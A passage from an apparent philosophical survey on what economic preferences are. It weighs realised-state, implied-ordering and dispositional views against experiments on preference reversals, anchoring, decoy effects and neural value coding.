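Beck also thinks Thoma's complaint about thin explanations proves too much. If it is uninformative to say that this mechanism led the woman to choose coffee, it seems just as uninformative to say that she chose coffee because she had carefully formed an overall preference for it. The complaint would then apply to preferences of every kind and give no special reason to prefer behaviourism.

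This is a good defence of the claim that preferences are mental, but it doesn't show that people have fine-grained attitudes. The mechanism might consist of a liking for coffee, a wish to stay calm and a tendency to remember meetings. Together these could produce all of the woman's choices, and we could call the whole mechanism her preference. But it would contain only coarse-grained attitudes and a way of applying them at the right time, without a separate comparison for each pair of detailed outcomes.

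### The ordering as an idealisation

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) accepts much of what Thoma says about people. To rank complete states of the world as the axioms require, people would need either to weigh a huge number of competing considerations or to have "a remarkably finely tuned gut". Since nobody can do this, he treats the complete ordering as an idealisation that is useful when there are few alternatives and the context is fairly stable.

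In the coffee example, Hausman would distinguish mornings when the woman needs to stay calm from mornings when she doesn't. The outcomes would still be coarse-grained, and her preferences between them could still depend on other circumstances. But this doesn't matter if those circumstances don't affect the choices the theorist wants to explain. Hausman calls this idealisation context independence, the assumption that preferences stay the same from one context to another.

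He adds that behaviourists need the same idealisation. Observers see only that the woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next. A theorist who has watched her for months may still be surprised when she has a sore throat and drinks tea on a day without stress. This is a fair point about observed choices, but Thoma also counts hypothetical ones. It may already be true that the woman would choose tea if she had a sore throat, even if no one has seen her do so. Her hypothetical choices may therefore be more detailed than the theorist knows.

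In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma agrees that idealisation is often harmless and can let economists work with fairly coarse-grained outcomes. She still objects that the level of detail that makes an agent's choices consistent need not be the level at which it makes sense to ascribe mental states to the agent.

Suppose that out of 100 mornings, the woman has an important meeting on 20 and a sore throat on 3 others. She drinks tea on those 23 mornings and coffee on the other 77. The table compares three models of her choices.

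| What the outcomes specify | Number of outcomes | Pairs to compare | Mornings predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drink | 2 | 1 | 77 |
| The drink and whether she has a meeting | 4 | 6 | 97 |
| The drink, the meeting and the sore throat | 8 | 28 | 100 |

The most detailed model fits her choices perfectly. But on 77 mornings she thinks only of the taste of coffee, and on the mornings with a sore throat she may think only of her throat. None of the three models describes what she has in mind every day, and making the outcomes more detailed makes the model match her thoughts less closely. If an economist insists that the preferences in the model also be her mental states, he may have to describe either her choices or her mind less accurately.

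Thoma therefore recommends choosing the level of detail only to fit the agent's choices, and then asking which mental states best explain the pattern in those choices. She expects these states will usually have coarser objects and be partial rather than total evaluations. A shopper, for example, may have attitudes to particular features of a basket of goods but none to the basket as a whole.

### What do they still disagree about?

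Thoma and Hausman agree that nobody has a complete ordering of worlds and that economists may sometimes pretend otherwise. They disagree about what the ordering idealises. Hausman thinks that people have some total evaluations and that the ordering exaggerates how many they have and how well these fit together. Thoma thinks that in many ordinary choices people have no total evaluation, because their partial evaluations lead directly to the choice.

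One way to investigate this is to look for cases in which considerations conflict but the agent has nothing to choose. Suppose the flatmate is making the drinks before the woman's meeting, and she can't tell him what she wants. She likes the taste of coffee better but wants to stay calm, so on balance she hopes he will bring tea. Her hope results from weighing two considerations, but it can't be a choice, because she makes none.

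The woman hopes for tea now, and she will be disappointed if the flatmate brings coffee. This is so even if, as a behaviourist could say, she would choose tea if she could. So weighing can produce an overall comparison that is a mental state. Thoma can accept this, because she allows that people sometimes form such attitudes. The example doesn't show that they form one before every choice.

It does show that a comparison can be total without being fine-grained. The woman's hope for tea before this meeting takes account of everything she currently finds relevant, but she doesn't have to represent the milk supply or the absence of other visitors. Hausman's definition requires only that a preference reflect the considerations the agent finds relevant, which is less than the axioms require. A mentalist could therefore say that the tired coffee drinker has a total preference for coffee, because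 only the taste matters to her that morning.

But that preference would last only as long as the circumstances. On the day of a meeting she would have a different preference, and no single ranking of coffee and tea would fit both situations. The detailed ordering in the model would then summarise how her preferences vary between situations, rather than describe one large preference state that she has all the time. Hausman would then be right that total evaluations are real, and Thoma would be mostly right about detail.

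### Dispositions with different causes

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, offers a third position. He thinks a preference is a disposition to choose in a certain way, given certain beliefs. An agent has a disposition to do B in circumstances C if its causal properties are such that it does B when C occurs. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water. People could rely on this long before chemists discovered why it happens. Guala represents an explanation of this kind as follows:

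C [+ causal basis] → B

For a preference, C includes the agent's beliefs and B is the choice. The brackets show that the explanation leaves out the causal basis, which is whatever makes the agent respond to C by doing B.

The basis of a preference can differ from one occasion to the next. In one of Guala's examples, Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time, he had a bad feeling in his stomach. The second time, he remembered being ill and decided against the pizza. By the third, he had formed a habit and didn't think about it. Guala says that Tony had the same preference throughout, even though three different mechanisms produced his choices.

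The basis can also differ between agents. Imagine someone choosing between three cars, X, Y and Z, which rank as follows on three attributes:

- Comfort: X, then Y, then Z.
- Speed: Z, then X, then Y.
- Price: Y, then Z, then X.

Weighing the attributes against one another takes effort, so the buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better on more attributes. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so her preferences form a cycle.

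A hiring committee can have a cycle with the same structure. One member ranks Smith first, then Jones, then Brown. Another ranks Brown first, then Smith, then Jones, and the third ranks Jones first, then Brown, then Smith. If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The buyer could escape her cycle by taking more time to weigh the attributes. The committee's cycle doesn't result from lazy thinking, since each member's ranking is transitive, so the committee would have to change its voting rules.

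Economists and biologists also ascribe preferences to other animals. Mice that have to work for different kinds of water adjust their behaviour systematically to the amount of work required. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala doubts that one science of the mind will explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots. He concludes that economists are right not to commit to a single account of what lies behind a preference.

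This differs from behaviourism in two ways. First, the circumstances include beliefs, which Guala does not try to reduce to behaviour, so he can allow for mistakes like Sam's with the wasabi. Second, Guala takes preferences to be real causes of behaviour, whose basis scientists can study. Some behaviourists come close to his position. *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, for instance, interprets a behavioural preference as a disposition of the agent. A behaviourist who accepts dispositions and beliefs has given up much of what made her position distinctive.

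Guala is less sympathetic to functionalism about committees than about people. A functionalist could say that the committee has mental states because something in it plays the right role. Guala replies that this would be useful only if psychology could explain committees as well as people. But he sees no reason to deny that Tony's preference is a psychological disposition, so his view is compatible with a modest mentalism about human agents such as Jack.

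The view that preferences are dispositions is not compatible with the implied-ordering view. A disposition needs a basis that already exists. If nothing in Jack would lead him to favour either dieting or risking his suit, he has no preference between them, even if a theorist can complete his ranking consistently. Dispositions can also form cycles, as the car buyer's do. An ideal ordering must be transitive, so it would have to remove or reverse at least one of her preferences.

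On Guala's view, Jack can still have preferences he has never formed, since his current attitudes may already dispose him to choose one scoop when he is wearing his suit after a large dinner. As with tacit preferences, an advocate of the realised-state view can accept that Jack has these preferences and deny only that they are fundamental.

### Does "preference" need a definition?

Economists may be able to avoid the dispute without explicitly defining "preference". In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner argues that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. He regards Hausman's total evaluations as a useful model of the theory, but not as what preferences are. On this view, economists can understand the word through its role in the theory, much as someone can learn what a bishop is by learning the rules of chess.

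According to Hausman, Angner also argues, among other things, that the economists who shaped the theory after the Second World War treated preferences as primitive and rejected attempts to explain their origin. Angner adds that cognitive science, together with evolutionary considerations, has fairly conclusively refuted the idea that preferences are demanding total evaluations. Hausman answers that economists can be wrong about what their own practice assumes, and that total evaluations needn't be demanding, because they can be careless. The second reply works for a comparison between two drinks but not for a complete ordering of worlds, which Hausman has already conceded people don't have.

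Angner is right that a theory can be useful before anyone defines its terms. But the formal conditions are not enough to define preference. The relation "at least as tall as" is complete and transitive among any group of people, but it isn't a preference. Hausman also notes that preferences can violate any of the axioms and still be preferences. If the axioms defined the word, Jack's two comparisons would not count as preferences until he had formed the other 118.

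Angner can say that the word also gets its meaning from how economists use it to explain and predict choices. That would exclude height, but it would not settle which comparisons Jack has, because economists use the word in the same way for shoppers who deliberate, shoppers who act from habit and committees that vote. If economists have no fixed definition, neither the realised-state view nor the implied-ordering view can be true simply because of what they mean by "preference". To decide between them, we would have to look at what goes on in particular agents.

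### New defences of revealed preference

Several philosophers, including Thoma, have recently defended a behavioural reading. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to the objections that such preferences would have to explain themselves and could not provide causal explanations. She rejects the view of explanation that both objections assume, and argues that a preference can explain a choice by showing how the choice fits into a wider pattern. The economist Ian Little made a similar suggestion in 1949, when he compared preferences to a map of England. The map describes nothing but the terrain, yet in his view it still explains the terrain.

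Beck considers whether behaviourists can also provide causal explanations. Some philosophers have tried to show this with an interventionist theory of causation, on which X causes Y if one could change Y by changing X and nothing else that affects Y. Beck tests the idea on the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Let L, L′ and L″ be any three prospects and p a probability above zero. The axiom states:

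L ≽ L′ if and only if pL + (1 − p)L″ ≽ pL′ + (1 − p)L″

For example, someone who prefers coffee to tea should prefer a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails to the same toss with tea in place of coffee. A behaviourist who takes preferences to be just choices, and who reads the axiom causally, has to say that the person's choice of coffee causes her to choose the coin toss with coffee.

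To test this, we have to change her first choice without changing whatever normally produces her choices. Beck mentions a scene in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* in which a lemonade seller reaches for his own hat but keeps ending up with another one. Suppose the woman similarly reaches for coffee and ends up with tea. Whatever disposes her to choose coffee is unchanged, so she will presumably still choose the coin toss that could win her coffee. Her first choice therefore doesn't cause the second, and something in her causes both. A behaviourist could insist that changing the first choice also means changing whatever produced it, but Beck asks how that position would then differ from functionalism.

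A better option for the behaviourist is to say that the agent's context causes her choices. Beck tests this on social norms. In Cristina Bicchieri's theory, a norm depends on people who prefer to follow it provided they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect them to. A behaviourist can restate this by saying that people follow the norm only in contexts where they have these expectations. Beck accepts that the restatement is possible but thinks it hides something useful.

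He borrows an example from Guala in which two men, Tony and Vince, give nothing towards a Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to contribute, and he regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret is evidence that he would give money if he expected others to. A mentalist can easily explain why, because we can infer from the regret what his preference depends on. A behaviourist could discover a correlation between regret and later donations, but she has no obvious reason to look for one.

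Beck concludes that preferences are states that cause choices, although economists can keep using the mathematical tools that behaviourists developed. His coin-toss argument gives good grounds for thinking that something lasting in the agent produces both choices, but it doesn't depend on what that something is. It could be a liking for the taste of coffee, which is the sort of coarse-grained attitude that Thoma thinks explains people's choices. So Beck can be right that behaviourism fails even if Thoma is right that people lack most of the fine-grained attitudes in the theory.

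In *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, Ross (2025) defends the core methodology of mainstream microeconomics by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance predicts how a thing will behave by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A theorist can take the stance towards Jack without finding a separate brain state for each preference. But the stance would not determine a complete ordering of Jack's worlds if several orderings that fit his two comparisons predicted his behaviour equally well.

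### Two options for the realised-state view

An advocate of the realised-state view could keep fine-grained preferences and say that an agent has only those she has formed. Thoma allows that people sometimes form them after thorough deliberation. But such preferences may not be fundamental. Thoma holds that they derive at least partly from coarser attitudes, and she cites Philip Pettit for the stronger claim that attitudes to an outcome's properties fully explain these preferences. If Pettit is right, no preference between detailed outcomes is fundamental, whether or not the agent has formed it.

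Thoma's weaker claim allows some fundamental preferences to be mental states the agent actually has. Suppose Jack dislikes dieting and dislikes risking his suit, but these attitudes don't determine which he dislikes more. When he decides that dieting is worse, he adds something his earlier attitudes did not contain, so his new preference is partly original, and it is a state he actually has. On this version, an agent's fundamental preferences would include the judgements she makes when her existing attitudes leave the answer open. She would probably have few such preferences, and none would exist before she made the judgement.

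The other option is to look for fundamental preferences among coarse-grained and partial attitudes. The coffee drinker prefers the taste of coffee to the taste of tea, and being calm in meetings to being nervous. She has these attitudes even when she isn't choosing a drink, can report them when asked, and acts on them in many different situations. If just four yes-or-no circumstances could affect her choice between two drinks, a full ranking of detailed mornings would have to cover 496 pairs. Her coarse-grained attitudes are much better candidates for lasting mental states than that ranking is.

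Partial attitudes, however, are not preferences in Hausman's sense, because each leaves out some of what the agent cares about. They also don't have to fit into one ordering. The woman can consistently favour coffee for its taste and tea for its calming effect, but she can't strictly prefer each to the other overall. Like Armstrong's partial preferences, each attitude supports a choice only if other things are equal. Some may be simple desires, such as a liking for coffee, rather than comparisons.

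These attitudes also don't settle every choice. Before a meeting, the woman's preference for the taste of coffee and her preference for being calm favour different drinks. To explain why she chooses tea, we have to suppose that calm matters more to her in that situation. She may have stored the strength of each attitude, or compared a calm meeting with a pleasant drink on some earlier occasion. Either way, the realised-state view has to count this weighting among the states she actually has. If she has no such weighting, her coarse-grained attitudes leave a preference gap that she can fill only by forming a new preference.

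## What do experiments show about preferences before a choice is posed?

When the coffee drinker takes tea before a meeting, she may already have had a weighting of taste against calm, or she may have made one up on the spot. Her choice alone doesn't show which. Psychologists and economists have looked for evidence by asking people to make the same comparison in more than one way. Someone who already ranks one thing above another should give the same ranking each time. Since the 1970s, researchers have often found that people's rankings change with the way they are asked, and some psychologists conclude that people construct their preferences as they answer.

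### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets that had roughly equal expected values. In each pair, the P bet offered a high probability of a small prize and the $ bet a low probability of a larger one. For example, a P bet might offer a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lose $1, while the $ bet offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their expected values are $3.86 and $3.85. Participants chose one bet from each pair and separately named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet.

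Suppose a student chooses the P bet over the $ bet but asks $4 for the P bet and $5 for the $ bet. If her prices reflect her preferences, she is indifferent between the P bet and $4, and between the $ bet and $5. Since she prefers $5 to $4, transitivity implies that she prefers the $ bet to the P bet, which contradicts her choice.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people reversed because they had no reason to answer carefully. In an experiment they published in 1979, some participants could win real money and others could not. Those who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet 56 per cent of the time without real stakes and 70 per cent of the time with them. Those who chose the $ bet priced the P bet higher only 11 per cent of the time without real stakes and 13 per cent with them. Real stakes did not weaken the pattern, and carelessness would not make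 reversals so much more common in one direction.

One explanation is that people's preferences between bets and sums of money are intransitive. Another is that people evaluate a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing between bets. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested these explanations by also offering a fixed sum, set between the prices a person had named. If the student above has intransitive preferences, she will take the $ bet over $4.50, $4.50 over the P bet, and the P bet over the $ bet. Only about a tenth of the reversals followed this pattern. In about two-thirds, the person had overpriced the $ bet, for example by asking $5 for it but then choosing $4.50 over it.

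People who show preference reversals may still have a preference between the two bets. Most of them make consistent choices, but their price for the $ bet is inconsistent with those choices. The experiments are strong evidence that people don't derive both their choices and their prices from a single stored value, but much weaker evidence that people had no preference before someone asked.

### Prices from arbitrary numbers

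In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Their answers could commit them to a real purchase. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest digits offered an average of $16.

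At $30, an average student in the first group would have bought the keyboard and one in the second would have refused. Students with high social security numbers are very unlikely to have always cared more about keyboards. Yet the students' relative prices were orderly. More than 95 per cent offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better-rated of two wines.

A person could produce both patterns if she already ranked the keyboard above the trackball but had not settled how much money a keyboard was worth to her. She would then have taken a value from the first question and kept to it. She would have had a preference gap between the keyboard and $30, and an irrelevant number would have determined how she filled it.

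Later experiments found weaker effects. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found little anchoring in the prices people put on ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much they wanted to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect than Ariely and his colleagues had. Arbitrary numbers can probably move some prices, but the gap between $16 and $56 is not a reliable measure of how much.

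### Adding an option nobody wants

Decoy experiments don't use prices. The experimenter first offers two options, each better than the other in one respect, and then adds a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an early study in which 93 people chose between pairs of cars, restaurants, beers and other products. Two weeks later they chose again from the same pairs, with a decoy added. The option that was better than the decoy in every respect increased its share of choices by nine percentage points.

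The psychologist Douglas Wedell obtained the same effect with gambles. One pair was an 83 per cent chance of $12 and a 67 per cent chance of $15, worth $9.96 and $10.05 on average. In one version the decoy was a 78 per cent chance of $10, which has a lower probability and a smaller prize than the first gamble but a higher probability than the second. In the other version it was a 62 per cent chance of $13, which has a lower probability and a smaller prize than the second gamble. In about 20 per cent of such paired problems, people switched from one gamble to the other between versions, each time choosing the one that was better than the decoy.

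The decoy effect has limits. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it mainly when people saw the options' qualities as numbers, and usually failed to find it when people could see or taste the products. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals*, made one of the main gambles worth more than the other. The decoy still had an effect when the difference was small but not when it was large. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the attributes explain part of the variation in how decoys affect them. A decoy therefore seems to matter mostly when someone finds two options hard to compare. In those cases she is most likely to have a gap in her preferences, but also most likely to misjudge a preference she has.

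### Does practice uncover preferences or create them?

Plott came to attribute the anomalies to inexperience. According to his 1996 discovered preference hypothesis, people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but with practice, feedback and a reason to care, their choices settle into a consistent pattern that reflects preferences they had all along.

There is evidence that practice reduces anomalies in people's preferences. In 1996 James Cox and Grether had people bid for bets in repeated auctions, and the usual pattern of reversals had largely disappeared after five rounds. People also typically ask more to give up a mug than they would pay to get one, but Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) found that this difference vanished when participants received training, practised for money and made their decisions anonymously.

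However, practice could make people's choices consistent by creating new preferences rather than revealing ones they already had. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (2003) found that people's bids in repeated auctions tend to move towards the prices they have seen. Someone who has watched the $ bet sell for $3.50 four times may bid $3.50 because other people do. Her bids will become more regular even if she had no view of what the bet was worth to her.

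Giving people different initial anchors can distinguish the two explanations. If Plott is right that practice uncovers what people already prefer, an early anchor should lose its influence as they gain experience. Ariely and his colleagues tested this by having students compete in small groups to be paid for listening to the unpleasant noise. Bids within a group moved closer together, but groups with different anchors did not converge on the same price. This favours construction, at least for an experience few people have had reason to price, though the weaker anchoring in later studies makes the result less decisive. Plott's hypothesis is more plausible for familiar goods, with which people have had plenty of practice before the experiment.

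### Decoys as information

Howes and colleagues propose an explanation of decoy effects that doesn't suppose anyone's preferences change. In their model, a person choosing between gambles makes a noisy estimate of each gamble's expected value by combining its probability and prize. She also compares the gambles one feature at a time, noticing, for example, that the first has a higher probability and a bigger prize than the decoy. These comparisons are easier and so more reliable. She then chooses the gamble with the highest expected value given both her estimates and her comparisons.

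A simple calculation shows why the decoy should matter to her. Suppose A, B and the decoy D have utilities drawn at random from the same distribution, and she knows nothing about them except that B is better than D. Without that knowledge, all six orders of the three options would be equally likely. Only three of them put B above D:

- B > A > D
- B > D > A
- A > B > D

B is above A in two of the three remaining orderings, so the probability that B is better than A has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The comparison with D is evidence that B is fairly good, and she has no similar evidence about A.

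In a real choice she also has her rough estimates. Suppose these make her 60 per cent confident that A is better, or odds of 3 to 2. If we treat the decoy as independent evidence with odds of 2 to 1 for B, the combined odds are 4 to 3 for B, and she switches. If she had been 80 per cent confident in A, the combined odds would be 2 to 1 for A, and she would stay with A. This fits Farmer and colleagues' finding that the effect disappears when one gamble is worth much more than the other.

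The model does well on several other tests. Wedell included a control in which the decoy did not favour either gamble, and neither the model nor his participants showed an effect. Reversals also become less common as people have less time to look at the options. Howes and colleagues explain this by assuming that time pressure makes the feature-by-feature comparisons less accurate. When they adjusted three parameters to Wedell's data, the model's average error was 1.2 percentage points. When they adjusted the parameters only to the rate of opposite reversals, the model still predicted the effect in the right conditions but overestimated its size.

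The evidence from phantom decoys is more mixed. A phantom is better than one of the options, but nobody can choose it. The model predicts that people will then avoid the option it beats. They did so in an experiment with lotteries. But when 262 people chose between consumer goods such as computers, 79 consistently moved towards that option and only 27 consistently moved away from it. The other 156 showed little or no clear effect.

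The inference to 2/3 assumes that D is a random option that happened to be worse than B. If a shopkeeper looks at B and then deliberately stocks something worse, B would beat D however bad B was, so the probability stays at 1/2. Experimenters choose their decoys this way, so people in these studies may be relying on a habit that serves them well elsewhere but gives them no information here.

Howes and colleagues conclude that reversals need not involve any change in preference. This is clearest for gambles, because a 67 per cent chance of $15 has an expected value whether or not anyone calculates it. With restaurants or beers, the person must instead estimate how good each option is by her own standards. The model shows that she could reverse her choice even if she had stable preferences to estimate, but not that she has such preferences or that they form a ranking. She could have stored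 only a rule for combining price and quality.

### The attitude as a disposition to sample

Thomas Icard explains variable judgements differently, in an account he developed for degrees of belief. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* (2016), he proposes that the mind often represents probabilities through a tendency to generate possibilities in certain proportions. On this view, if someone thinks a kitchen probably has a stove, their internal model of rooms usually produces a stove when it produces a kitchen.

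His illustration is the Galton box, a board of evenly spaced pegs with slots underneath. Balls dropped from the top bounce off the pegs and pile up in the slots in a bell curve. The arrangement of the pegs produces this curve, although nothing in the box represents it.

A mechanism like this can be very compact. Icard considers rooms that may contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink and a stove. There are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities one might ask about, such as how likely a chair is if there is a window. A small network with one number for each of the ten pairs of objects determines them all. In his example, the probability of a stove is 0.30, or 0.56 if the room has a sink. The person can't look up the 0.56 and can only imagine some rooms with sinks and see how many have stoves. Icard doesn't claim that every judgement works this way. A belief about an unsolved problem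 in mathematics, for instance, may rest on what experts say. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, use a similar idea to explain why people's probability judgements are often incoherent.

### Two agents with the same mathematics

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz compares these two approaches in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*. In her example, a diner is nearly indifferent between eggplant and Xi'an noodles but leans towards the eggplant. She then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always liked less than Xi'an noodles, and starts to lean towards the Xi'an noodles instead. Her choices appear to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who prefers A to B when they are the only options does not prefer B to A when other options are added.

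Aronowitz first describes the diner with what she calls the structural model, adapted from Howes and colleagues. The diner has a stable ranking of the dishes but can learn about it only by taking noisy samples. The Lanzhou noodles are a hint about what she already prefers. This goes a little beyond the original model, in which people compare the options' visible features and need not consult a ranking in their own minds.

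Aronowitz extends Icard's idea from belief to preference. Her dispositional model keeps the same sampling process, but the diner's preference is the diner's disposition to produce certain samples. The ranking behind the samples is only a theorist's abstraction, like the bell curve in the Galton box.

Suppose each sample the diner draws has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the eggplant, and she orders whichever dish most of her samples favour. With one sample she orders eggplant 60 per cent of the time, with three about 65 per cent, and with 101 about 98 per cent. The structural and dispositional models both predict these orders, but they disagree about whether any of them are mistakes. On the structural model, she prefers eggplant throughout, so with a single sample she orders the wrong dish 40 per cent of the time. On the dispositional model, she makes no mistake, because her preference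 is just the tendency that produces these orders.

| | Structural model | Dispositional model |
|---|---|---|
| The diner's preferences | The ranking behind the samples | The disposition to sample |
| Do they satisfy the independence condition? | Yes | No, or the condition doesn't apply |
| Do her choices always reflect them? | No | Yes |

Aronowitz considers three ways to decide between the models and finds problems with each. One is to ask which model is closer to the ideal agent of decision theory. But the arguments for that ideal concern only what an agent does or would do, such as accepting a series of bets that is certain to lose money, not how the agent works inside. The models also fall short of the ideal in different ways, and nobody has shown whether it is more rational to have consistent preferences or to choose in line with the preferences one has. Even if one model represented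 people as more rational, favouring it for that reason would be unfair when researchers are trying to find out how rational people are.

Another way is to look at the brain. Aronowitz grants that if scientists found a tidy, explicit ranking there, the dispositional model would look needlessly complicated. But failing to find one would not refute the structural model, since the ranking could be implicit. Scientists could not find an explicit ranking of possible worlds, because Pollock's calculation shows that no brain could hold one.

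The remaining option is to prefer the simpler or more explanatory theory. This works at the extremes. If someone's choices varied wildly, it would explain little to say that she had a perfect ranking she could hardly ever consult. If her choices were almost perfectly consistent, it would be odd to talk about samples rather than the single ranking they all fit. Aronowitz thinks people are somewhere in the middle, and psychologists disagree about where.

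### Testing the realised-state view

Aronowitz's argument makes it hard to test the realised-state view by studying choices, because both of her models describe an agent with the same actual mechanism. On the structural model, the diner has a stable ranking, which can count as a realised preference even though she has trouble reading it. On the dispositional model, she actually has only a disposition, and the ranking is what her answers would approach if she could take more and more samples. That ranking resembles the ideal completion that the implied-ordering view relies on. Neither finding that decoys change the diner's orders nor finding that her orders are consistent would therefore show whether she had a prior ranking.

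A researcher would therefore need to say in advance what counts as having a preference, for instance that it already influences the agent before anyone poses the question. Choosing this criterion is a philosophical task that more data would not replace. Economists who try to find out what would benefit people by removing errors from their choices also depend on such a criterion, because they assume that people have underlying preferences which the errors distort.

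Experiments can still make one model less attractive. Aronowitz points out that the structural model fits best when repeated sampling brings a person closer to a fixed answer. If the diner settles on eggplant whatever menu she saw first, her samples at least have something stable to be about. If people with different anchors settle permanently on different answers, a defender of the structural model has to add a bias that experience never removes. At some point it becomes simpler to say that there was no ranking. On this test, the business students probably ranked the keyboard above the trackball, and probably had no ranking of the keyboard and $30.

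### Does the brain assign values?

Neuroscientists have tried to study preferences more directly by recording brain activity. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, recorded from a region just behind the eyes while monkeys chose between different amounts of different juices. If a monkey is equally likely to take one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth three of B to it. Some neurons' firing followed the value of an offered or chosen juice, calculated this way, regardless of where the offers appeared or how the monkey moved to choose.

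In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to a juice the same way whatever the alternative is. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this with a diner whose response to steak is the same whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If her brain gives each dish a fixed value and she chooses the dish with the highest value, her choices will be transitive without her having to compare every pair.

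Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain doesn't normally choose by using economic values, meaning numbers on a single scale that measure how much each good is worth, whatever else is available. They point out that people can choose between an orange and a car without working out what either is worth, and that simple rules, such as comparing options on one attribute at a time, predict many choices well. They also cite Lichtenstein, Slovic and Ariely to support the view that people compute preferences when a decision comes up.

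Hayden and Niv's main objection to the recordings is that many neurons respond to relative value. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the monkey could also get a better one, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Such neurons seem to reflect a comparison the brain has already made, so they can't be what it uses to make that comparison. Hayden and Niv add that most neurons in the region show no relation to value. Since experimenters usually offer only a few rewards, some neurons that distinguish one reward from another will appear to follow value by chance.

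*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* partly answers the first objection. Neurons can fire only so fast, so they may adjust to the range of offers. If a neuron has 20 extra spikes a second to cover offers from 0 to 2 drops, each drop adds 10 spikes. If the offers go up to 10 drops, each drop adds only 2. In the paper's experiments, changing the range did not change monkeys' preferences, so some later stage must correct for the neurons' adjustment. A neuron's response can therefore depend on the context even though the value the monkey acts on does not. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports both kinds of signal in people. Epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains put values on snacks in an auction. Activity at some sites followed the value of the current snack, and activity at other sites also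 depended on the values of earlier snacks.

Stimulation experiments show that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex helps to cause choices, so the signals there are probably not a mere by-product of choice. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that a weak current made monkeys choose as if a particular offer had become more valuable, while a strong one made their choices more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers without changing the value of either. It is less clear that the signals use a common scale, because a current that strengthened a tendency to choose one juice could have much the same effect as one that raised its value.

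Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent amounts of value, they should respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together much as they respond to a different offer worth 0.2 ml, even when the monkey has never seen the combination. They knew of no one who had tried this. The test would also be relevant to Pollock's proposal that people add stored values together.

### Learning what to choose without learning values

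As an alternative, Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain learns directly what to choose. Suppose an animal can take any of four actions, which lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than expected and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. After enough practice, its tendencies to take the four actions might have strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always gets 3 drops, the maximum. But these tendencies rank the actions in only three of the six possible pairs, those that include the third action, so they don't favour 2 drops over 1.

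Hayden and Niv support this with a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of another two lost money less often. They then chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, which they had never compared. They tended to choose the one from the losing pair. This would be bizarre if they had stored how much money each option brought them, but it makes sense if they had stored only whether each option was the better or worse of its pair. The result does not rule out stored values, since people could have stored a value for each option relative to its pair.

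On either reading, the participants' answer to a question they had not been asked was fairly predictable, and it came from comparisons they had made. An ideal ordering based on their liking for money would have given the opposite answer. The experiment also provides the kind of evidence that Schulz's argument for preferences over desires needs, because an option's appeal depended on what it had been presented with.

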